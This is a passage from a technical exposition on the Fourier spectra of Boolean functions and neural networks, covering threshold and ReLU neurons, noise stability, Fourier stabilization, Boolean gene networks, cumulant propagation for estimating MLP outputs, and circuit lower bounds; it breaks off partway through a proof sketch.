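The true minimum is unknown, but *A robust Khintchine inequality, and algorithms for computing optimal constants* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012) showed that it exceeds ½ by some fixed amount. The preprint *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound* (Fang and Wang, 2026) raises the lower bound to 0.551 and credits the language model GPT-6 with the argument that gives this figure. The conjectured minimum is 2/π, or about 0.637.

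That number comes from the majority function. By symmetry, each single-input coefficient of n-bit majority is the average of |x₁ + … + xₙ| divided by n, so W₁ is the square of the average absolute value of (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n. By the central limit theorem, this scaled sum approaches a standard normal variable, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), so W₁ approaches 2/π. O'Donnell also gives the limits at higher degrees.

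| Inputs to majority | W₁ | W₃ | W₅ | W₇ | Above 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 | | | |
| 5 | 0.703 | 0.156 | 0.141 | | |
| 7 | 0.684 | 0.137 | 0.082 | 0.098 | |
| Limit | 0.637 | 0.106 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.181 |

So when a neuron has many inputs and only counts votes, more than a third of its Fourier weight is on products of three or more inputs. The hard threshold creates these terms, and each is tiny. With 101 inputs, each single-input coefficient is about 0.08, and each of the 166,650 three-way coefficients is about 0.0008 in size.

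Majority does not have the lowest degree-1 weight among linear threshold functions for every number of inputs. *A Counterexample to the "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture* (Jain, 2017) gives the example sgn(2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅). Its single-input coefficients are ½, ½, ¼, ¼ and ¼, so its degree-1 weight is 11/16, or 0.688, slightly below five-bit majority's 0.703. Both weights are above 2/π, so the example does not contradict the conjecture that 2/π is the minimum.

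A single threshold neuron can't compute a function that has less than half of its weight at degrees 0 and 1. A neuron can meet this bound without being close to linear, because the constant term can hold nearly all of the weight. For example, the AND of ten inputs is true on one of 1,024 rows, and its constant term has weight 0.996. The remaining weight is the function's variance, which is split equally among the 1,023 non-empty sets of inputs. Only ten of those sets are single inputs, so about 1% of the variance is linear. If a neuron's output is true on exactly half the rows, the constant term is zero, so at least half of the weight must be at degree 1.

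O'Donnell proves a partial converse for Boolean functions whose single-input coefficients are all small. The degree-1 weight of such a function can barely exceed 2/π, and if it comes close to 2/π, the function is close to the threshold function that uses those coefficients as its weights. An analyst who finds such a spectrum in a larger network's output can therefore replace the network with one neuron and get nearly the same truth table.

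### Sensitivity to noise

A function's noise sensitivity is the probability that its output changes when each input bit flips independently with probability δ. It equals (1 − Stab_ρ)/2, where Stab_ρ is the function's noise stability and ρ = 1 − 2δ. Peres proved in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* that the noise sensitivity of every threshold function is at most a constant times √δ, regardless of the number of inputs or their weights. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm had earlier proved a weaker bound, with δ^(1/4) in place of √δ.

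O'Donnell's version of the proof needs only facts about influence. For δ = 1/m, we put each input at random into one of m groups, then pick one group at random and flip every input in it. Each input flips with probability 1/m, independently of the others. We then fix the grouping and a random starting row, and let one new bit per group control whether that group flips. The inputs in a group flip together, so their contributions to the total add up, and the output is a threshold function of the m new bits. The influence of each new bit equals the absolute value of its degree-1 coefficient. The squares of these coefficients sum to at most 1, so their absolute values sum to at most √m. The average influence is therefore at most 1/√m, which bounds the probability that flipping a random group changes the output.

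At δ = 1%, the bound is 10%. The output of a function that copies one input changes 1% of the time, that of majority on many inputs about 6.4%, and that of the parity of 100 inputs about 43%. If an analyst flips 1% of a unit's inputs at random and the output changes 20% of the time, the unit is not a threshold function of those inputs.

For small δ, a refinement of the argument lowers the leading term from √δ to √(2/π)·√δ. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) asks whether the constant can be lowered further to 2/π, the constant for the majority function.

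Since high-degree terms are the most sensitive to noise, Peres's bound also limits their weight. A threshold function's weight at degree k and above is at most a constant times 1/√k. Majority's weight declines at this slow rate, and about 5% of it is still above degree 100 when the number of inputs is very large.

### Fourier stabilization

Peres's bound concerns random flips, but someone disguising malware will choose to change the features of a file that have the most effect. *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization* (Raviv, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) uses degree-1 coefficients to make neurons harder to fool in this way.

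One measure of a neuron's robustness is how far its inputs must move, on average, to bring its total L(x) to zero. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the individual inputs, so flipping a bit from +1 to −1 adds 2. The shortest way to reach zero is to change only the input whose weight is largest in absolute value, so the distance from row x is |L(x)| divided by that absolute value. A neuron with one dominant weight is therefore easy to attack.

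For a neuron h with a fixed constant term, the method looks for new weights vᵢ between −1 and 1 that maximize the average of h(x) times the new weighted sum plus the constant. By Plancherel's identity, the part of this average that depends on the weights is Σ vᵢĥ({i}), which is largest when vᵢ is +1 for positive coefficients and −1 for negative ones. For any input that affects the output, the coefficient has the same sign as the original weight, so the method doesn't need to estimate coefficients or use the training data. The Fourier analysis proves that this choice of weights is optimal.

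Jain's five-input function, for example, has weights (2, 2, 1, 1, 1) and an average distance of 1.375. Stabilization changes the weights to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which gives five-bit majority and raises the average distance to 1.875. This makes the function more robust but changes its output on 2 of the 32 rows, or about 6%.

Raviv and colleagues also bound this loss, but the bound is too loose to be useful for small neurons. Even at its tightest, it is about 1.4/√n for n inputs, or 63% for five.

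In a whole network, they stabilized only some first-layer neurons, which they chose greedily while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. They tested two-layer networks on two collections of PDF files, some of them malicious, and on a set of social-media posts labeled for hate speech. On the first PDF collection, PDFRate, stabilization raised accuracy under one attack with a budget of 10 from nearly zero to 70%, and the stabilized network was 98% accurate without an attack. On the second, Hidost, accuracy under two attacks rose from nearly zero to 60%, with 99% on unmodified files. The effect on hate speech was much smaller overall. Stabilization also helped networks that had already been trained on attacked examples, in one case raising accuracy under attack from about 20% to 80%.

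The guarantee covers the average distance over uniformly random inputs. Real PDF features are not uniformly random, so the evidence for the method on real files is experimental. The guarantee also does not cover the individual distances of the rows closest to the boundary. The derivation assumes binary inputs, and only the first layer of these networks has them. For sigmoid and ReLU neurons, the method is a heuristic.

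### ReLU neurons

A ReLU neuron returns a real number, so it computes a pseudo-Boolean function. The smallest interesting case is ReLU(x₁ + x₂). It equals 2 when both inputs are +1 and 0 on the other three rows, so each of its four coefficients is 2/4 = ½, with a positive sign:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂).

The neuron only adds its inputs, yet it has a pair term as large as its linear terms. The bend in the activation function creates it. To see how, take any activation function φ and a neuron φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). Averaging its output times x₁x₂ over the four rows gives

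f̂({1, 2}) = ¼[φ(b + w₁ + w₂) − φ(b + w₁ − w₂) − φ(b − w₁ + w₂) + φ(b − w₁ − w₂)].

This is a second difference of φ. The first two terms give the effect of switching x₂ when x₁ is +1, and the last two subtract its effect when x₁ is −1. The coefficient is nonzero only if those effects differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the pair coefficient as the interaction left over after the single-input terms. If all four totals fall on one straight piece of φ, the two effects are equal and the coefficient is zero. For a smooth φ and small weights, the coefficient is approximately w₁w₂φ″(b), so it depends on how sharply φ curves near b.

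A ReLU bends only at zero. Changing the constant b in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + b) shifts the sums for the four possible inputs relative to that point.

| b | Outputs at (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1), (−1, −1) | Expansion | Pair term's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 2 + x₁ + x₂ | 0% |
| 1 | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 5/4 + ¾x₁ + ¾x₂ + ¼x₁x₂ | 5% |
| 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ | 33% |
| −1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂ | 33% |
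| −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none |

For other weights, the pair coefficient is zero if |b| ≥ |w₁| + |w₂|. Otherwise, its magnitude is the smaller of (|w₁| + |w₂| − |b|)/4 and min(|w₁|, |w₂|)/2, and it has the same sign as w₁w₂.

The pair term's share is at most a third in a two-input neuron whose activation function never decreases. Switching x₁ from −1 to +1 changes the output by 2(f̂({1}) + f̂({1, 2})) when x₂ is +1 and by 2(f̂({1}) − f̂({1, 2})) when x₂ is −1. With such an activation function, these two changes cannot have opposite signs, so the pair coefficient is no larger in size than the coefficient on x₁ and, by the same argument, the coefficient on x₂. XOR has a pair term but no linear terms, so a single ReLU neuron cannot compute it, even if we rescale the output and add a constant.

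This limit does not apply to an activation function that falls and then rises. Since |x₁ + x₂| = 1 + x₁x₂, one neuron with the absolute value as its activation function computes XOR up to a constant. The absolute value is the sum of two ReLU neurons, and *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) uses this sum to build parities in several layers.

When a neuron has more than two inputs, the inputs outside a given pair change the constant in the two-input formula, and the pair coefficient is the average of that formula over all their settings. For neuron A of the first example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1), the constant is 2 when x₃ is +1 and 0 when x₃ is −1. The table gives pair coefficients of 0 and ½ for these constants, and their average is the ¼ in A's expansion. These contributions cannot cancel in a ReLU neuron, because the second difference never has the opposite sign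 to w₁w₂. They can cancel in a threshold neuron such as three-bit majority, which becomes the AND of x₁ and x₂ when x₃ is +1, with a pair coefficient of −½, and their OR when x₃ is −1, with a pair coefficient of +½. These average to zero, so majority has no pair terms.

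## How does the spectrum change from layer to layer?

A neuron's spectrum depends on the spectra of the signals it receives. Each input bit has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, on the set that contains only that bit. Exact rules for sums, products and activation functions then give the spectrum at every node.

### Sums, products and activation functions

The spectrum of a weighted sum of signals is the same weighted sum of their spectra, and a bias adds to the constant coefficient. Terms can cancel, but the only new term that can appear is the constant, so the sum's degree is never higher than the highest degree among the signals.

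The product of two parities χ_S and χ_T is, as before, the parity of the inputs that belong to exactly one of the sets. Mathematicians write this set as S △ T and call it the symmetric difference. Multiplying out two full expansions and collecting the pairs of terms that produce the same set U gives

coefficient of f·g on U = Σ f̂(S) ĝ(S △ U), with the sum running over all sets S.

This operation is a convolution. As an example, multiply OR by AND. Four pairs of terms produce x₁x₂:

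(−½)(−½) + ½·½ + ½·½ + ½·½ = 1.

The four products that contribute to the constant term cancel, as do the four for each single-input term. OR times AND is therefore x₁x₂, which is XOR. This matches the truth table, since OR and AND differ exactly when one input is true and the other is false.

A product can also have a lower degree than its factors. For example, x₁x₂x₃ times x₁x₂ is x₃.

Ordinary ReLU layers don't multiply signals directly, but their activation functions have the same effect. A neuron's total z takes only finitely many values over the truth table. If it takes m different values, some polynomial of degree at most m − 1 agrees with the activation function on all of them, and each power of z is a repeated product. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the total is 2, 0 or −2, and at all three values

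ReLU(z) = z/2 + z²/4.

Since z² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ = 2 + 2x₁x₂, this gives ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂, where the x₁x₂ term comes from z². This matches the earlier expansion from the truth table.

With many inputs, the polynomial becomes awkward to work with, so it is usually easier to compute z on every row of the truth table, apply the activation function to each value, and convert the results back to coefficients with the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform.

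If every neuron is Boolean and has k inputs, each layer multiplies the degree by at most k. After L layers the degree is at most k^L, and it never exceeds the number of the network's inputs. A network of two-input gates therefore needs at least four layers to compute the parity of sixteen bits.

### Two networks for XOR

No single threshold or ReLU neuron computes XOR, but two hidden neurons are enough. One such network is

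ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1.

Call the two neurons P and N. The rules give these coefficients.

| Node | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Total for N | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| N | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| P + N − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

N is P with both inputs negated, which flips the signs of the linear terms and leaves the pair term unchanged. Adding P and N cancels the linear terms and gives the pair term a coefficient of 1.

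Another network uses threshold neurons for OR and AND and subtracts one from the other.

| Node | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for OR | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Total for AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| OR − AND + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here the linear terms have the same sign in both neurons and cancel in the subtraction, while the pair terms have opposite signs and reinforce each other. The two networks have the same output spectrum but different hidden spectra.

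The difference is small, though. In every row of the tables, P = OR + 1 and N = 1 − AND, so the ReLU network is the OR/AND network with both hidden signals shifted by 1 and the sign of AND reversed. This is hard to see from the weights and activation functions.

This matters when an analyst tests what a neuron does by removing it. Setting N to zero leaves P − 1, which is OR. Setting the AND neuron to zero leaves OR + 1, which is 2 when both inputs are false and 0 otherwise. If the analyst instead replaces each neuron with its average value, which is ½ in both cases, both networks compute ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

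A more substantial change is to use the neurons "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁", which have the expansions

G = ½ + ½x₁ − ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

H = ½ − ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

Their sum minus 1 is again XOR. But P − N is x₁ + x₂, which gives the number of true inputs, while G − H is x₁ − x₂, which identifies the true input when only one is true. A later layer could get the number of true inputs from a weighted sum of P and N, but not from G and H, because no linear combination of G, H and a constant gives x₁ + x₂.

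### Noise in a tree of gates

In some networks, a single number per layer is enough to estimate how far a disturbance at the inputs spreads, without computing every Fourier coefficient.

Suppose we have a tree of gates, in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate and no two branches share an input. Suppose also that every gate is balanced, meaning it returns true on exactly half the rows of its truth table. Let x and y be random input strings whose bits at each position have correlation ρ, and let f₁, …, f_k be the functions that feed the top gate g.

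Each fᵢ is balanced, so fᵢ(x) and fᵢ(y) are both fair coin tosses. By the definition of noise stability, the correlation between them is Stab_ρ(fᵢ). For two fair ±1 variables, the correlation fixes the whole joint distribution. The branches share no inputs, so the pairs for different i are independent. If all the branches have the same noise stability ρ′, the top gate therefore receives two random strings whose matching bits have correlation ρ′, exactly as if these were raw inputs with that correlation. Hence

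Stab_ρ(g(f₁, …, f_k)) = Stab_ρ′(g).

Applying the gate's noise stability formula once per level gives the noise stability of such a tree. XOR changes ρ to ρ², and three-bit majority changes it to ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. The table starts from ρ = 0.9, where each input bit flips with probability 5%.

| Levels of gates | XOR: correlation | XOR: chance of a changed output | Majority: correlation | Majority: chance of a changed output |
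|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 5.0% | 0.900 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.810 | 9.5% | 0.857 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0.656 | 17.2% | 0.800 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.430 | 28.5% | 0.729 | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.185 | 40.7% | 0.643 | 17.8% |

The XOR column is easy to check because two levels of XOR compute the parity of four bits, which has noise stability ρ⁴ = 0.656.

The composed formula also contains the weight at each degree, since W_k is the coefficient of ρᵏ in the noise stability. Substituting the majority formula into itself gives, for the majority of three majorities on nine bits,

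(144ρ + 75ρ³ + 27ρ⁵ + 9ρ⁷ + ρ⁹)/256.

The weight at degree 1 has fallen from ¾ to 9/16, and some weight is now as high as degree 9. A third level multiplies the degree-1 weight by ¾ again, to 27/64. This is less than ½, so no single threshold neuron can compute the three-level function, although every gate in it is a threshold neuron.

For weak noise, only the slope of Σ ρᵏW_k at ρ = 1 matters. This slope is Σ kW_k, the total influence, which is 2 for XOR and 3/2 for majority. Each level multiplies a small chance of change by roughly its gate's total influence. Total influences multiply exactly across levels, so two levels of majority give 3/2 · 3/2 = 9/4, which matches the weights of the nine-bit function. A balanced gate has no weight on the constant, so its total influence is at least 1. It equals 1 only if the gate copies or negates one input, so every other balanced gate amplifies weak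 noise.

### Unbalanced gates and random Boolean networks

The analysis of AND gates requires an extra number, because their outputs aren't equally likely to be 0 or 1. The theory for this case comes from the study of Boolean networks, which Kauffman proposed in the late 1960s as models of gene regulation. In these networks, each node holds one bit and all nodes update together, each applying a Boolean function to the bits of K other nodes. Running such a network for t steps is equivalent to passing its initial state through t layers.

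The main question in this field is whether the effect of flipping one node spreads to more nodes over time or dies out. According to Heckel and colleagues, Kesseli and colleagues were the first to apply Fourier analysis to this question. Kesseli's group derived results about when the paths from two initial states converge, and about Derrida maps, which give the fraction of nodes that differ between two copies of a network as a function of the fraction that differed one step earlier.

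For balanced gates, a Derrida map is noise stability written in terms of the fraction of bits that differ, h = (1 − ρ)/2, instead of the correlation ρ. The XOR rule ρ → ρ² becomes h → 2h(1 − h). The slope of the map at h = 0 is the total influence. Rämö, Kauffman and colleagues (2007), in *Measures for information propagation in Boolean networks*, call a network stable if this slope is below 1, critical if it equals 1 and chaotic if above 1.

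The slope is an average, and single runs can differ from it a lot. Rämö and colleagues model the spread of a flip as a branching process, in which each changed node changes a random number of others at the next step. Their equations imply that in a network with randomly placed connections and a slope of 1.5, a single flip still dies out about 42% of the time.

Seshadhri, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing short-term stability for Boolean networks over any distribution of transfer functions*, extended the Fourier approach to unbalanced gates. They track the imbalance δ, which is the average of the ±1 values in the network. If the inputs to a gate are independent and each has mean δ, then the average of any parity of r inputs is δʳ. Taking the average of the gate's Fourier expansion therefore gives

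δ at the next step = Σ σ_r δʳ,

where σ_r is the sum of the gate's coefficients on sets of size r. The coefficients aren't squared here, so their signs matter. If nodes draw their gates at random from some collection, σ_r is the average over that collection.

The effect of a flip depends on the imbalance too. Let I(δ) be the average total influence of the gates when each input has mean δ, counting influence as the probability that a flip changes the output. Seshadhri and colleagues prove that the expected number of changed nodes after t steps is

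I(δ₀) · I(δ₁) · … · I(δₜ₋₁),

where δ₀, δ₁ and so on come from the recurrence. If the imbalance settles at a value δ*, a flip spreads when I(δ*) is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

In a network of two-input AND gates, a flip dies out because the imbalance δ grows from layer to layer. If every layer's inputs were uniform, AND would have total influence I = 1, and a flip would change one node per layer on average. But the recurrence ½ + δ − ½δ² takes δ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.875 as more nodes become false. An input to AND matters only if the other input is true, so I falls from 1 to ½ and then to ⅛. After three steps the expected number of changed nodes is 1 · ½ · ⅛ = 1/16. This matches a direct count. Three levels of AND compute the AND of eight bits, and each bit matters only if the other seven are true, which has probability 1/128, so the total influence is 8/128 = 1/16.

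Seshadhri and colleagues' own example concerns the spread of a belief. Each person listens to three others. A fraction β of people adopt the majority view among those three, and the rest adopt the belief only if all three hold it, which makes them AND gates. The recurrence shows that if β is at most ⅔, the belief dies out from any starting point other than unanimous acceptance. Above ⅔, there is a tipping point at

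δ* = −3(1 − β)/(3β − 1).

At β = 0.8, for example, δ* is about −0.43, so the belief takes over only if more than about 71% of people hold it at the start. At the tipping point, I is about 1.29, and one person's change of mind tends to spread.

The proof requires that the nodes affecting a given node form a tree when traced back through time. In a large random network with n nodes, this is very likely for up to about (log n)/K steps. Simulations with mixtures of threshold functions, and with functions in which one input can decide the output alone, agreed with the formula.

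### Shared inputs

The rules for sums, products and activation functions hold in any network. The shortcuts for noise and imbalance assume that the branches are independent, and can be badly wrong when they aren't.

For example, if both inputs of an XOR gate are x₁, the output is always x₁ · x₁ = 1 (false), so noise never changes it. The tree rule gives a noise stability of ρ², but the true value is 1.

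Shared inputs can also change the mean. Suppose that a majority gate receives x₁, x₂ and their XOR. All three signals are balanced, and any two of them are independent, so the tree rule predicts a balanced output. Substituting them into the expansion of majority gives

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ − ½(x₁ · x₂ · x₁x₂) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂,

which is OR. The three-way term has become a constant because every input in it appears twice.

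In a fully connected layer every neuron reads the same inputs, so the tree rule is at best an approximation for an ordinary neural network. Evidence from Boolean networks is mixed on how much this matters. *Perturbation propagation in random and evolved Boolean networks* (2009) tested whether repeatedly applying a one-step Derrida map predicts the differences after several steps, which should work if correlations between nodes are negligible. The predictions were good for random networks, even fairly small ones, but not for evolved networks. *The effect of network topology on the stability of discrete state models* (2009) found that predictions for tree-like networks also held in networks with many feedforward loops, where one node affects another both directly and through a third.

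Sharing inputs was therefore a problem in the networks shaped by selection, but it is not always one. Training also selects a network's connections for what they compute together, so results for random networks may not carry over to trained ones.

Heckel and colleagues avoided some of this problem in their study of a gene-regulation model of the bacterium *E. coli*. The model is a layered network without feedback. It has 798 nodes, 145 of which are inputs. They substituted the functions into each other until each of the other 653 nodes was a direct function of the inputs. Each of these nodes depended on at most eight inputs, few enough to compute its spectrum exactly while accounting for shared inputs.

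Substitution can also show that an apparent input has no effect once the functions are combined. Heckel and colleagues report six such inputs. Their one worked example doesn't simplify as they claim. With the gene fnr on and oxyr off, their printed formula for the gene mara still depends on salicylate, the input they say has no effect. One of the formulas may contain a misprint.

They then compared how sensitive nodes are to an input with how much information the input provides about them. They had proved that a set of inputs that carries much information about a node must also influence it, but an influential set need not carry much information, as XOR shows. In the *E. coli* model the two measures agree better, because every function is unate. They summed the information each input provides about each of the 653 nodes and found 37 bits for external oxygen, 20.9 for leucine and 19.3 for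 glucose, but little for most other inputs. Glucose has more outgoing connections than oxygen, 99 against 73, so ranking inputs by their number of connections would have wrongly put glucose above oxygen.

Heckel and colleagues also replaced the functions with random ones while keeping the connections. They then needed about twice as many inputs to reduce their upper bound on the remaining uncertainty to 50 bits. The small number of informative inputs therefore depends on the functions as well as the connections. Each original function's total influence was close to the minimum for its balance of true and false outputs, either because it had few inputs or because it nearly always gave the same output. These results assume that the model's inputs are independent, but the nutrients around a real bacterium may not be.

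### Exact tracking and truncation

Exact spectra soon become too large to store as depth grows. One three-bit majority gate has 4 nonzero coefficients. In a tree of majority gates, if each branch has s nonzero coefficients, the next level has 3s + s³, with 3s from the linear terms and s³ from the product of all three branches. This gives 76 at the second level, 439,204 at the third and about 8 × 10¹⁶ at the fourth, which has only 81 inputs. Tracking noise stability through the same tree, by contrast, takes only one number per level.

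The usual remedy is to keep only the terms up to some degree. With 100 inputs, there are 5,051 sets of at most two inputs and 166,751 sets of at most three, compared with about 10³⁰ sets in total. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error from dropping terms equals their total weight. Applying a ReLU can't increase this error, because a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Weighted sums can increase it, since errors in many signals can add up.

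A high-degree term is not always safe to drop, because later layers can turn it into a low-degree term. If a later step multiplies x₁x₂x₃ by x₁x₂, the result is x₃, so dropping the three-way term removes a linear term from a later layer. If a later step squares a signal that contains c·x₁x₂x₃, that term contributes c² to the constant, so a small error in a high-degree term can become an error in the average output.

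The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on AI alignment, has studied how to truncate with such later effects in mind. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that alternate an exact step of a computation with a step that simplifies the result. One application is estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". With 1 for a satisfied clause and 0 for an unsatisfied one, this clause has the expansion

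7/8 − ⅛(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃).

Multiplying all the clauses gives a function that is 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 elsewhere. Its constant coefficient is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. The exact product can have a huge number of terms, so the method simplifies it after multiplying in each clause. Because the distribution of the remaining clauses is known, the method can keep the parts of the current function that are likely to matter most to the final constant coefficient. ARC reports that this roughly matches or beats random sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

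### Cumulant propagation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables instead of bits. The method estimates the average output of a particular randomly initialized MLP from its weights, without running it on any input. If the inputs were bits, that average would be the constant Fourier coefficient.

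The Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are the counterparts of parities for a standard normal variable z, and they are orthogonal. There is one of every degree because z² is still random, whereas the square of a ±1 bit is always 1, so parities need no higher powers of a single input.

The method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order 3 and above are zero for Gaussian variables, so they measure how far the activations are from being Gaussian. The method keeps the cumulants up to some order K and updates them from layer to layer.

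1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix, it multiplies the cumulants of order k by k copies of the matrix. This step is exact, like the rule for weighted sums of spectra.
3. At each activation function, it expands the function in Hermite polynomials around each neuron's estimated mean and variance. It truncates the expansion and combines the coefficients with the incoming cumulants to estimate the outgoing ones.
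4. At the output, it returns the estimated means.

If the totals Zᵢ and Zⱼ of two neurons are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of their activations after an activation function φ is

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σ (1/k!) · cₖ(i) · cₖ(j) · Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ, with the sum running over k ≥ 1,

where cₖ(i) is the Hermite coefficient of degree k for neuron i. This has the same form as noise stability, in which the weight at degree k is multiplied by ρᵏ. Similar maps describe how correlations change with depth in wide random networks.

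In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or about 0.06 at width 256. Its powers shrink quickly, so the sum needs few terms. But when i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so truncating the sum causes a large error. Wu and colleagues fix this by also expanding powers of the activation function, such as φ², which gives the variance directly. For odd K, they also track a single total from the cumulants of order K + 1. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped falling as the network became wider.

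With the corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ at fixed depth. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and found the same trend for ReLU in experiments. When the target error is small enough, their best version takes n times less computation than sampling, up to constant factors.

In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often took longer to run than sampling, because the group had made no serious attempt to optimize it for hardware.

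The method's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. When the output neuron was a threshold that almost never fired, the method estimated its firing probability with a relative error below 30%, even for events a hundred times rarer than sampling could reliably detect with similar computation.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with depth as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. At K = 3, going from 4 to 32 layers would then multiply the error by 512. They leave open whether any such method can match sampling in very deep networks.

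*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) tests an estimator that combines cumulant propagation with learned corrections on networks of width 256 and depth 32. It is a write-up of an entry in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, not a peer-reviewed paper, and the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote its text. The estimator's mean squared error was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, roughly four times that of an efficient form of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic.

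According to the write-up, the third-order cumulants were the main obstacle. Updating all of them exactly would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the contest's computing budget. Pepper instead tracked only the cumulants involving at most two different neurons, which required less computation. In the deeper layers, this approximation explained about 50% of the variation in the true values, compared with 93% for the full calculation. When Pepper supplied the true third- and fourth-order cumulants of each neuron, the error from a Gaussian approximation fell from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The formula for the mean therefore worked well at this depth, but computing its inputs accurately took too much computation. The result applies to one computing budget and one set of approximations, so it doesn't show that the method must fail in deep networks.

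Trained networks are harder still, because the method assumes that high-order cumulants shrink with width, and training can make particular ones important. ARC suggests giving the estimator extra information about which cumulants to track, updated at each training step, but has not yet shown that this works.

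## Does a simple spectrum mean a simple network?

Many networks can compute the same function, so the function's spectrum can at most indicate the size of the smallest one. Three functions of ten bits show that the spectrum is unreliable even for that.

### Three functions with nine gates each

The parity of ten bits has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. The AND of ten bits uses all 1,024 coefficients. Its expansion is

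AND(x) = 1 − 2 · (1 − x₁)/2 · (1 − x₂)/2 · … · (1 − x₁₀)/2,

because the product equals 1 when every input is true and 0 otherwise. Multiplying it out gives a constant of about 0.998 and 1,023 other coefficients of size 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. For n bits, their size is 2^(1−n).

The inner-product function splits its inputs into pairs, takes the AND of each pair and returns the XOR of the results. XOR is multiplication, so with ten bits the function is a product of five two-input ANDs. Each AND has four coefficients of size ½, and the ANDs share no inputs, so every coefficient of the product has size (½)⁵ = 1/32 and the spectrum is flat. By Parseval's identity, no Boolean function of ten bits can have a smaller largest coefficient.

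All three functions need exactly nine two-input gates, the minimum for any function that depends on ten inputs. Parity takes nine XORs, AND takes nine ANDs, and the inner product takes five ANDs and four XORs. Most functions of ten bits need more than 60 gates. There are at most (16(s + 10)²)ˢ circuits with s gates, since each gate computes one of sixteen functions and takes its two inputs from the ten bits and the other gates. At s = 60 this bound is about 2⁹⁷⁶, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten bits.

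The three functions rank differently when the network has other building blocks. A single threshold neuron can compute the AND of ten bits, as sgn(x₁ + … + x₁₀ + 9), but it can't compute either of the other two functions because they have too little weight at degrees 0 and 1. Parity takes ten hidden threshold neurons and an output neuron. Hidden neuron k fires when at least k inputs are true, and adding the ten signals with alternating signs gives 1 if the number of true inputs is odd and 0 if it is even.

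A network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers needs very many gates to compute parity. Suppose we write parity as an OR of ANDs, where each AND may negate some of its inputs. If an AND omitted one of the ten bits, flipping that bit would change the parity but leave the AND true. Each AND must therefore include all ten bits, so it is true on only one row of the truth table. Parity is true on half the rows, so the formula needs 512 ANDs, or 2^(n−1) for n bits. More layers reduce the number of gates, but Håstad proved in the 1980s that for any fixed number of layers, it still grows exponentially in some power of n.

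### The Linial–Mansour–Nisan theorem

Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that small circuits of this kind have nearly all their spectral weight at low degree. The circuits consist of AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and negation is free. If such a circuit has depth d and M gates, then, as *On (not) computing the Mobius function using bounded depth circuits* (2011) states the bound,

weight above degree t ≤ 2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20).

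Parity has all its weight at degree n, so the theorem gives another proof that it needs exponentially many gates at fixed depth.

The main ingredient of the proof is Håstad's switching lemma, as *On the Pauli Spectrum of QAC0* (2023) notes. The argument has three steps.

1. Fix most of the inputs at random and leave the rest free. An OR of small ANDs then usually collapses to a short decision tree, a procedure that reads a few inputs one at a time and then answers.
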